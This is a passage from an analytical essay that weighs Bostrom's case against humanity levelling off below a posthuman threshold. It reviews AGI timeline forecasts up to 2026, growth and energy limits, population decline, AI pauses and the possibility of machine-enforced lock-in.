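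Bostrom makes three criticisms of this. The trends might not continue for another four decades. Kurzweil also chose fast-moving fields, whereas economic growth reflects every useful innovation in proportion to its economic importance, and the world economy has taken about 20 years to double. Finally, exponential progress implies that technology now advances vastly faster than it did in the remote past, which is far from clear. The historian Vaclav Smil, for example, considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history.

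The choice of trend makes a large difference. Over forty years, a technology that doubles every two years improves about a million-fold, while an economy that doubles every twenty years grows fourfold. This makes Bostrom's point about selection seem the most damaging of the three. Kurzweil could reply that computing deserves extra weight because computers may eventually replace labour, as they do in Hanson's growth model, but his case would then depend on what machines can do, and the charts of other technologies would add little to it.

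An exponential curve also has no natural turning point. Kurzweil can get a year like 2045 from one only by assuming how much computing power is enough, and that assumption can't come from the trend.

### Has the date kept receding?

Bostrom remarks in an endnote that the expected date of the singularity has receded by roughly one year per year. That is about right on average, since the date moved 45 years later in the 40 years between Good's forecast and Kurzweil's. But it moved unevenly, by 23 years in the 28 years between Good and Vinge, then by 22 years in the 12 years between Vinge and Kurzweil. Three forecasts by different people about slightly different events are also weak evidence of a trend.

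The anonymous Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes a 1965 forecast by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. Good made his forecast the same year, and their dates differed by 15 years. The archive also attributes to Marvin Minsky, another founder, a 1970 forecast of average human intelligence in three to eight years, and quotes Moravec's 1988 forecast of humanlike computers by around 2010. Because the archive collects failures, it can't show how often forecasters are right. But apart from Minsky, all these people put the date 20 to 40 years ahead. If each new generation of forecasters does the same, the predicted date will keep moving later even if nobody revises a forecast.

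If the predicted date had kept receding by one year every year after 2005, forecasters in 2026 would expect a singularity around 2066. Most forecasts since 2020 have moved earlier instead. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers estimate when unaided machines will outperform people at every task. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047. A 13-year shift in one year also suggests that few of them held their earlier view very firmly.

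Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, seem to have shortened their timelines too. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate was about a 20% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. Their answers to a 2026 survey, described below, imply about a 40% chance by 2047 of a milestone that is probably harder to reach.

Individual forecasts have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which machines surpass people in 2027. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Within a year, the group had returned its forecasts to 2027. On average, forecasts no longer follow Bostrom's pattern, but the predicted dates haven't moved steadily closer either.

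### Forecasts made in 2026

Some people think artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

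Two of Google DeepMind's co-founders expect AGI soon. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg had put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65%, by which he means a system that can do at least the kinds of intellectual things people typically can. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Demis Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, his definition of AGI, in two to three years. He proposes an "Einstein Test", which almost no human could pass, to check whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity.

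Outside experts gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The survey's milestone is a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

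| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Brockman | AGI, undefined | already here |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | full range of human cognitive abilities | in two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Sentinel | much better than the best human at every cognitive task | median 2039, without a slowdown or catastrophe |
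| Superforecasters on the panel | better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI experts on the panel | the same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

The forecast in the fourth row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest revision. Members of Sentinel, another forecasting group, gave dates from 2028 to 2050.

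The panel's medians of 2050 and 2047 assume that the milestone arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their answers imply only about a 40% chance of reaching it by 2050. On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance by 2065. Interpolating between the two dates suggests that the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because medians of separate questions don't combine exactly.

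The panel also estimated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. The experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, a 24% chance that it would rank with farming, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. They therefore saw about a one-in-three chance of a change at least as large as farming, although their median date for AGI sounds cautious. Nine months earlier, the average rating had been slightly lower among experts and clearly lower among superforecasters.

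### How far definitions explain the gap

Much of the gap between estimates of "already here" and 2050 comes from differences in what people mean by AGI. The panel's definition would exclude AI that outperformed professionals in every office job except one, as well as a system that did everything but at ten times the cost of a person. A system could meet Legg's standard years before it met the panel's.

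Forecasts can depend on wording even when two questions seem to ask nearly the same thing. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is very hard to justify. The respondents may have thought about robots, regulation or customers' preferences when they read "occupation", or they may have given inconsistent answers.

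Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent to this survey gave only three year-and-probability pairs for a milestone. To report a single date, analysts have to decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

A panel question can also be awkward because it asks people to predict the panel's own verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced this panel, needed a correction after critics objected to how it presented such a question.

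But definitions can't explain the whole gap. Sentinel's milestone is harder than the panel's, yet Sentinel's median date is eight to eleven years earlier. Lifland and colleagues and the expert panel differ even more sharply. Both have in mind AI that can do essentially all professional intellectual work, but Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039.

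Some of that difference comes from the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, and from the panel's requirements on cost and agreement. The panel also answered before AI systems produced their most impressive mathematical results, so some members would probably give earlier dates now. But it would take many such adjustments to account for a difference of more than a decade, so these people also seem to disagree about how fast AI is improving and how hard the remaining work is.

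### A forecast that moved in three months

The AI Futures Project's forecasts deserve a closer look because their reasoning is unusually explicit. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Let U be that speed-up now and V the speed-up at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the model assumes that U − 1, the gain from AI, doubles every D months. The time remaining is then

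months left = D × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's founders, used a present speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the forecast is the spring of 2028. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 adds nearly a year to the forecast. Starting from 2 with a doubling time of three and a half months brings it forward to late 2027.

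Less than three months later, the group brought its forecasts forward because of METR's report on Anthropic. METR put the speed-up in progress there at 1.9 times and AI's share of it at 80%. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

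They concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

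Most of these methods rely on figures from or about Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A surprise this large is also a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model, particularly when outsiders can check so little of METR's evidence. Lifland and colleagues admit that they wrote quickly and may have made errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion. The METR report is a reason to expect faster progress, but it seems too thin to support a forecast for a particular year.

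### How past forecasts fared

Recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

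Some recent forecasts of AI progress were too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

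Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but it did so less than two years after the survey. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw anything like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

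While the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel was still open, AI also nearly reached the level the experts had forecast for the end of 2026. They had predicted the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI could complete with 80% reliability. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours. The same experts expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2030. If the length doubled only once a year from 3.1 hours, AI would reach eight hours by the autumn of 2027.

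The longer record is more mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers had forecast 32 milestones, and concluded that their forecasts had the pace about right overall. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts look fairly good. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were clearly too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%.

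Forecasters on all sides are also overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges, as wide as they liked, that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On an example question about competitive programming, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right, and people were similarly overconfident on the other questions.

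Not all of these errors suggest that AI will transform the economy early. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. People have underestimated company revenue and progress on problems with checkable answers, but it is too early to tell whether they have also underestimated how soon AI will outperform professionals in every office job. Expecting capable AI sooner also doesn't settle how it will affect the economy, and Karger and colleagues found in March 2026 that most of the disagreement was about those effects.

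### Should anyone believe company leaders?

Company leaders have an interest in predicting early dates, which help them raise money, recruit staff and justify spending on data centres. But they also see models that outsiders can't, and for the last 18 months their forecasts have been better than most. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they say something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to 18. Applying that rule to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would give a range from 2028 to 2035, although Todd derived it from much shorter forecasts.

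Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recalls Elon Musk's failed prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind's researchers still didn't consider the models of mid-2026 general enough to count as AGI, a lower standard than the one Musk predicted AI would meet. The same article quotes Dario Amodei's forecast of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, which has about a year left to come true.

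Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers it unlikely to come true and too vague to test properly. The criticism of vagueness seems fair, because a leader who predicts a date without defining a test can later declare success, as Huang and Brockman did, or say that the term meant something harder.

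Recent accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. People who always predict fast progress will look good whenever progress is fast, and the last 18 months were exceptionally fast. Simon and Minsky, who also predicted fast progress, would not have topped a ranking of forecasters in 1985. Other forecasters have motives too. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow down, and an early date makes that more urgent. Academics who have spent years dismissing the idea may be reluctant to change their minds. None of this makes a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to prefer forecasts with definitions, probabilities and predictions that someone can check along the way.

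### How long would the transition take?

Proposed durations range from less than a year to several decades. At the short end, Bostrom describes Vinge's singularity as a virtually overnight transformation. In the slightly slower *AI 2027* scenario, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, well under a year later. A simple model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, gives about a year to superintelligence if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, which would require r to stay above 1.

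The AI Futures Project has revised its own model to forecast somewhat slower progress. The August version accounts for the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a better method, which makes very fast intelligence explosions less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that surpasses top experts, in case the model had missed other delays. But he thinks a transition of more than five years would be quite unlikely once AI also speeds up chip design and production.

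History suggests a few years, for what such arguments are worth. On Hanson's pattern, the economy would begin doubling every few weeks or months and would be unrecognisable within a decade. *The next technological revolution could come this century* uses different data and reaches a similar result. It estimates that farming took about 2,000 years to become established in any one place and that the industrial revolution took about 80 years in Britain. If the next revolution is shorter by the same factor, it should take

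80 × 80/2,000 ≈ 3 years.

By the same method, humans waited about 2,900 centuries for farming and then 88 for industry. If the wait shrinks by the same factor again, the next revolution would come 2.7 centuries after the industrial one, or about 70 years from now.

This calculation rests on even fewer ratios than Hanson's, so it is closer to a sanity check than a forecast. If farming took 200 years to become established instead of 2,000, the estimate rises from three years to about 30. The essay warns that better evidence should outweigh the calculation. The calculation does help answer the objection that a revolution this century, or one lasting only a few years, would be too unlike anything in history to take seriously.

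People who think adoption sets the pace naturally estimate decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend that view against *AI 2027* and explain why they think a middle ground between the two is hard to find. One reason may be that *AI 2027* estimates how long it takes to get from human-level machines to superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with how long institutions take to change. Both could in principle be right, if a year of explosive progress in the laboratory were followed by thirty years of slow adoption. They would then disagree about whether superintelligence could speed up adoption.

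Growth rates give another way to compare the possibilities. At a growth rate of g a year, output grows a hundredfold after

ln 100/ln(1 + g) years.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 156 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 18 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 7 years |

If the economy grew 3% a year, someone born today would probably not live to see it grow a hundredfold, although their great-grandchildren might. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase would take about 18 years. With Hanson's two-week doublings, it would take about three months.

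The last row is hard to reconcile with how long drugs take to develop. If the economy doubled every year, output would grow a hundredfold in about the time that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, will have taken to reach a regulator's decision. Either such growth would greatly shorten drug development, or people would become far richer long before anyone knew whether a treatment for ageing worked.

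## Whether humanity could still level off below the threshold

Even if the forecasters are wrong about every date, it does not follow that humanity will level off. For that to happen, something would have to stop technology below every posthuman threshold and keep it there.

### Stopping now and stopping later

Bostrom describes two versions of a plateau, and stasis near the present level is the less plausible one. Its timing would be unlikely, and it would break several long trends at once. If the world economy kept growing at the pace of the half century before 2007, it would be almost 50 times richer by 2100, and one modest-sized country might then be as wealthy as the whole world was in 2007. Machines have since done original mathematics, which rules out a plateau at the 2007 level, though anyone can restate the view with 2026 as the final year.

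Growth could continue for a while and then stop without making the present generation special, but to keep humanity below the threshold, it would have to stop while still within the human condition. Bostrom draws that condition as a narrow band among all the possible levels of development, so a process that could stop anywhere would probably stop outside it. He admits that the drawing is only schematic, and nobody can measure how wide the band is. A better approach is to ask what could make technology stop within it.

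### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Bostrom's general reason for doubting that humanity would level off is what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. The way someone pours determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring. Funding decisions would therefore affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones arrive.

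The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. Or people might never develop a feasible technology, even while they continued to work on everything else. Even if the conjecture is true, research could cease, or people could obtain a capability and decide not to use it.

Research effort doesn't move into neglected areas by itself, the way sand slides into empty corners. Bostrom expects neglected technologies to be developed anyway, because better instruments and general understanding make them easier until a tiny effort is enough. That seems right for technologies that people merely ignore, but it is less convincing for those they actively suppress, since a tiny effort is also the easiest for a government to stop. Because the conjecture covers only "important" and "basic" capabilities, its defenders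 also have some room to dismiss any capability that never arrives.

Machine intelligence would make the conjecture more plausible, because machine researchers could work on subjects that no person wants to spend a career on. A problem that needs a thousand years of one researcher's time would take a million AI agents less than nine hours, if they could divide up the work and it required no slow experiments.

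### Physical law and difficulty

Bostrom considers three possible causes of a plateau: physical law, technical difficulty and refusal. He finds no physical law that rules out a posthuman condition. To judge what is physically possible, he recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physics and computer simulation to study devices that nobody can build yet. The existence of human brains proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible. There is no equally direct proof that a person could live for 500 years, but nobody has identified a law that forbids it.

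Difficulty is a more promising explanation for a plateau, though most kinds of difficulty only cause delay. If a posthuman condition required a thousand advances in sequence, each taking ten years, humanity would still get there in 10,000 years. Humanity would level off permanently only if every route included at least one step that people could never take.

Bostrom suggests that an impossible step might be an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers can't build by trial and error or from parts they can test separately. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding safety mechanisms to complex systems can backfire because the mechanisms interact in unexpected ways. Adding guards at a site, for example, also adds people whom an attacker could recruit. If each guard had a 1% chance of turning traitor, the chance of at least one traitor would be about 10% with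 ten guards and 63% with a hundred. In 2000 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made the related argument that software development had run into a complexity barrier.

Progress in AI is evidence against such a barrier to building capable machines. Developers train neural networks by a huge amount of trial and error, and they can improve a network without understanding every part of it. Making a superintelligent system safe could be a much better example of Bostrom's impossible step, because people might not survive a serious error to learn from it. But that difficulty would lead to disaster or to a decision not to build the system, and would not by itself make technology level off.

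Each extra route therefore makes a plateau less likely. Suppose barriers have an even chance of blocking biotechnology and, independently, an even chance of blocking nanotechnology. The chance that they block both is one in four. If machine intelligence is a third independent route with the same odds, the chance that they block all three is one in eight. However, the routes may not be independent, since a general decline in humanity's ability to do research would affect all three at once.

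One version of that worry is that modern societies can't become much more complex. Bostrom replies that it is unclear whether the necessary technologies would require more complex societies. His reply is a little weaker for machine intelligence, because advanced chips already depend on very expensive factories and suppliers in many countries. A shortage of people would be a simpler common cause.

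### Running out of researchers

Birth rates in many countries are now low enough that the population will eventually shrink. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, but United Nations figures from 2019 put the average at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) asked what would happen to living standards if the world's population fell indefinitely.

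He used the formula that economists have since applied to AI research, with the population in place of research effort and the stock of knowledge in place of software quality. As the population falls, people produce fewer and fewer new ideas, and all the ideas still to come add up to a limited gain. In the simplest case, where ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), income per person eventually levels off at

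e^(g/η)

times its present level, where g is its current growth rate and η is the rate at which the population falls. If both are 1% a year, people end up about 2.7 times as rich. When Jones allowed for ideas getting harder to find, the final gain was only 60% to 90%, and knowledge covered half the distance to its ceiling in roughly a century. He calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

Jones's model is probably the most concrete account of how growth could stop short. Judged by wealth alone, a world 90% richer than today's would fall far short of the posthuman condition. But it wouldn't be a stable plateau, because the population would keep falling. At a decline of 1% a year, eight billion people would become fewer than one in about 2,300 years. If the population stabilized before then, the model implies that living standards would start rising again without limit.

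Incomes might rise extremely slowly. One of Jones's estimates of β is about 3, and at that value a constant population starting from 1% growth would need some 33,000 years to become ten times richer. Population decline could therefore explain a very long stagnation, but making it permanent would take extinction or some other cause.

Jones says his results are not a forecast. Groups with high birth rates might come to make up most of the population. Medicine might reduce mortality to zero, so that the population could grow despite low fertility, though that would itself pass the lifespan threshold. He also mentions that AI might make people good enough at producing ideas for growth to continue.

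If the population fell by 1% a year, AI would need to raise the amount of research done per person by only just over 1% a year to keep total research from shrinking. By comparison, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a different growth model, in which productivity can grow faster than the population shrinks if research is productive enough.

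Machine intelligence might only delay the Empty Planet if research has weak links of its own, a possibility that *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions in a review of work on AI and growth. If some step always needed a person, a vanishing population would eventually hold back research however many machines were helping.

### Growth that has to end somewhere

Even without a population decline, economic growth can't continue forever at its present rate. Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that the galaxy does not contain enough atoms to sustain it for another 10,000 years. If output grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it is multiplied by

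1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

In *The future of growth*, Vinding quotes Hanson's estimate that the galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Some readers replied that creativity could keep improving the quality of life without using more materials, and Karnofsky answered them in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. People might well get more value from each atom than they do now, but it is very hard to picture a single atom providing a whole civilisation's worth of value.

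Growth must therefore slow down at some point, and Karnofsky lists stagnation, an explosion that runs into its limits, and collapse as the alternatives to steady growth. A slowdown would lead to Bostrom's plateau only if growth levelled off below the posthuman threshold, and a civilisation could pass that threshold long before it ran out of atoms. At 2% a year, output grows a thousandfold in about 350 years.

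Limits on energy would take effect much sooner. According to *Sustainability*, a 2007 paper on long-lived civilisations, if energy use grew 2% a year from 17 terawatts in 2010, it would equal all the sunlight falling on Earth after 466 years and the Sun's entire output after 1,533 years.

Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, whatever its source. A rough calculation from the assumptions in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) suggests that with 2% growth from the 2010 level, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 500 years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that exponential growth in energy use would dangerously heat a planet within about a thousand years. A technological species could then die out, stop increasing its energy use, or move some of its industry into space. It might also gain time by blocking some sunlight.

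These are limits on energy use, and meeting most of the posthuman criteria takes little extra energy. A treatment that stopped ageing, for example, might take no more energy than an ordinary drug. The exception is the criterion of a trillion people, who would need around 2,500 terawatts if each used as much energy as the average person in 2010. That is less than 2% of the sunlight reaching Earth, but about 20 times the 127 terawatts that *Sustainability* sets, somewhat arbitrarily, as the point where heat from energy production would cause a climate crisis. A civilisation that stayed on Earth might have trouble meeting the population criterion, at least if its people used as much energy as we do.

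Rapid growth would only mean reaching the limits sooner. If energy use rose by 30% a year, it would increase 10,000-fold in 35 years. An economic explosion could therefore end in a plateau within a lifetime, but the economy would by then be so large that the plateau would very probably be above the threshold.

### What refusal would require

People might also stop technological development by choice, or create institutions and attitudes that stopped it unintentionally. Bostrom thinks this explanation faces four difficulties. Enough people would have to turn against new technology to overcome its present momentum. They would have to stop development in every country, and stop any underground movement that wanted to continue it. The halt would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond. And the methods used to maintain it must not themselves create a posthuman condition, as global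 mind control might.

A ban on advanced AI would not be enough to meet these requirements, since other technologies could still change human life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. But Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and suggest genetically engineering a team of supergeniuses to help humanity do it safely. A world that followed this plan would block the AI route to the posthuman condition but begin to move towards it through genetic enhancement.

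*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and to build other things instead. The proposal rejects particular machines but leaves most technological development alone, so someone could support it and still hope that people will live for 500 years.

Enforcement would also get harder if research continued, and a treaty that controlled only large data centres could become useless within a generation. If algorithms kept improving as fast as they did in the seven years after GPT-2, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one in about 12 years. This is only an illustration, because some of the improvements work much better on large computers, but it explains why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as chips.

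### Shelved models and summit talks

Events in 2026 show that AI companies and governments sometimes hold back, but nothing they have done resembles a permanent refusal. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Axios then reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would change who could use the models, but the companies could go on improving them.

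Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Later that month, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

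Guardrails and a framework for managing risks are both designed for continued development. These events are some evidence about the first of Bostrom's difficulties, because they suggest that unwillingness can grow quickly when people become alarmed. They provide almost no evidence that countries could agree to stop, let alone keep the agreement for 10,000 years.

### How long should a pause last?

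Most serious proposals to slow AI development are for a pause, which would still allow humanity to reach a posthuman condition later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long a pause would be best for people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

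(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. Nearly all of this startling result comes from the assumption about ageing. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the risk at the start and s the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

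(1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, and if it falls by half every year, about four. If it falls by only 1% a year, the model recommends launching immediately, because people would die of other causes faster than waiting made the launch safer. After the nine-year wait, the remaining risk of killing everyone would still be about 19%.

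More elaborate versions allow for risk aversion, for people who care less about the distant future, and for tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. In these versions, the best policy is often a pause of a few months or years after developers can build the system but before they fully deploy it. Bostrom, whose slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the actual system to study.

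In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations. Bostrom openly states this restriction and postpones the wider question, but Häggström thinks he is responsible for choosing which question to publish first. Häggström also doubts that people value extra centuries of life in the way the model assumes, and guesses that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of human extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

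Leaving out future people most affects the conclusion about how long a pause should last. If they count, extinction would mean losing far more than the lives of those now alive, and Bostrom found in earlier work that very long delays could in theory be worthwhile for that reason. Häggström's guess about the average person sounds plausible, but he gives no survey to support it.

Neither of them argues for a plateau. If people paused for a thousand years and then built superintelligence safely, they would still reach a posthuman condition. A pause matters here mainly because it could become permanent without anyone choosing it.

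Bostrom describes how humanity might level off below the threshold by postponing a dangerous launch every time the date arrived. Someone who has decided to swim may likewise keep hesitating at the edge of cold water, because the unpleasant moment is always the next one. Even if a society didn't waver in this way, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and by then other healthy people would have replaced them.

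Competition would normally end this procrastination. If the leading developer pauses alone, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government's moratorium can last longer. An international ban is the most likely to become permanent, since tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue.

The deaths that motivate Bostrom's paper would also create pressure to lift a prohibition on superintelligence, because everyone who was old or seriously ill would have a reason to want it lifted as long as people believed that superintelligence could cure ageing. That pressure would weaken if ordinary medicine found a cure first, and Bostrom accepts that waiting much longer could then make sense. But the world would probably have passed the lifespan threshold by then, so the world in which superintelligence was easiest to refuse would no longer be on a plateau.

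### Machines that could enforce stasis

No past regime has lasted tens of thousands of years, partly because rulers die and supporters change sides. Machine intelligence could remove some of these weaknesses. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on far fewer human supporters. Rulers could also make an AI system's loyalty permanent much more easily than a person's. If one government controlled the world, it would have no foreign rivals either, and its constitution might last an extremely long time.

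Writers on the subject call such a state lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the best extended discussion. Its central idea is that a digital system can store its goals exactly, keep many copies and correct any errors, so an institution run by such systems need not drift from its goals as human institutions do. Finnveden and his co-authors think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

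If those goals included technological stasis, machine intelligence would produce the plateau it was supposed to make unlikely. Bostrom allowed for something similar in 2009. He thought a plateau was more likely to last than recurrent collapse because a very stable political system with much better surveillance and population control might choose to preserve the status quo.

This fits awkwardly with his fourth difficulty, that the means of refusal might themselves be posthuman. Machines might prevent all research into ageing, brains and AI while people go on working, raising children and dying at about eighty. This world would fail the first five criteria, unless the machines counted as persons. It would meet the sixth only if losing the power to change humanity's future were as profound a change as living for 500 years. Daily life would still be recognisably human, so it seems more natural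 to call this a plateau.

Lock-in makes a state of the world stable, but it doesn't determine which state. Rulers who controlled superintelligent machines could use them to stay alive. To keep humanity below the threshold, they would have to give that up themselves and deny it to everyone else. Some religious or political movements might do so, but most rulers presumably would not, so lock-in above the threshold seems more likely than lock-in below it.

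The evidence for lock-in is also thin. Karnofsky relied on the idea in his essays on the importance of this century, and in *Weak point in "most important century"* he concedes that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". Nobody has kept a digital institution stable for even a century. Even a goal that is copied exactly might be reinterpreted when circumstances change, as constitutions are.

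Machines could also kill everyone. Extinction would rule out both a lasting plateau and a posthuman future for humanity, so a high risk of it makes each less likely.

### When small chances add up

In Bostrom's last argument against a plateau, small chances of leaving it add up, just as small chances of building human-level machines do. If the chance of leaving is p in every year, the chance of still being there after t years is

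(1 − p)^t.

With a yearly chance of 0.01%, 37% of such civilisations would still be on the plateau after 10,000 years, but only 0.0045% after 100,000.

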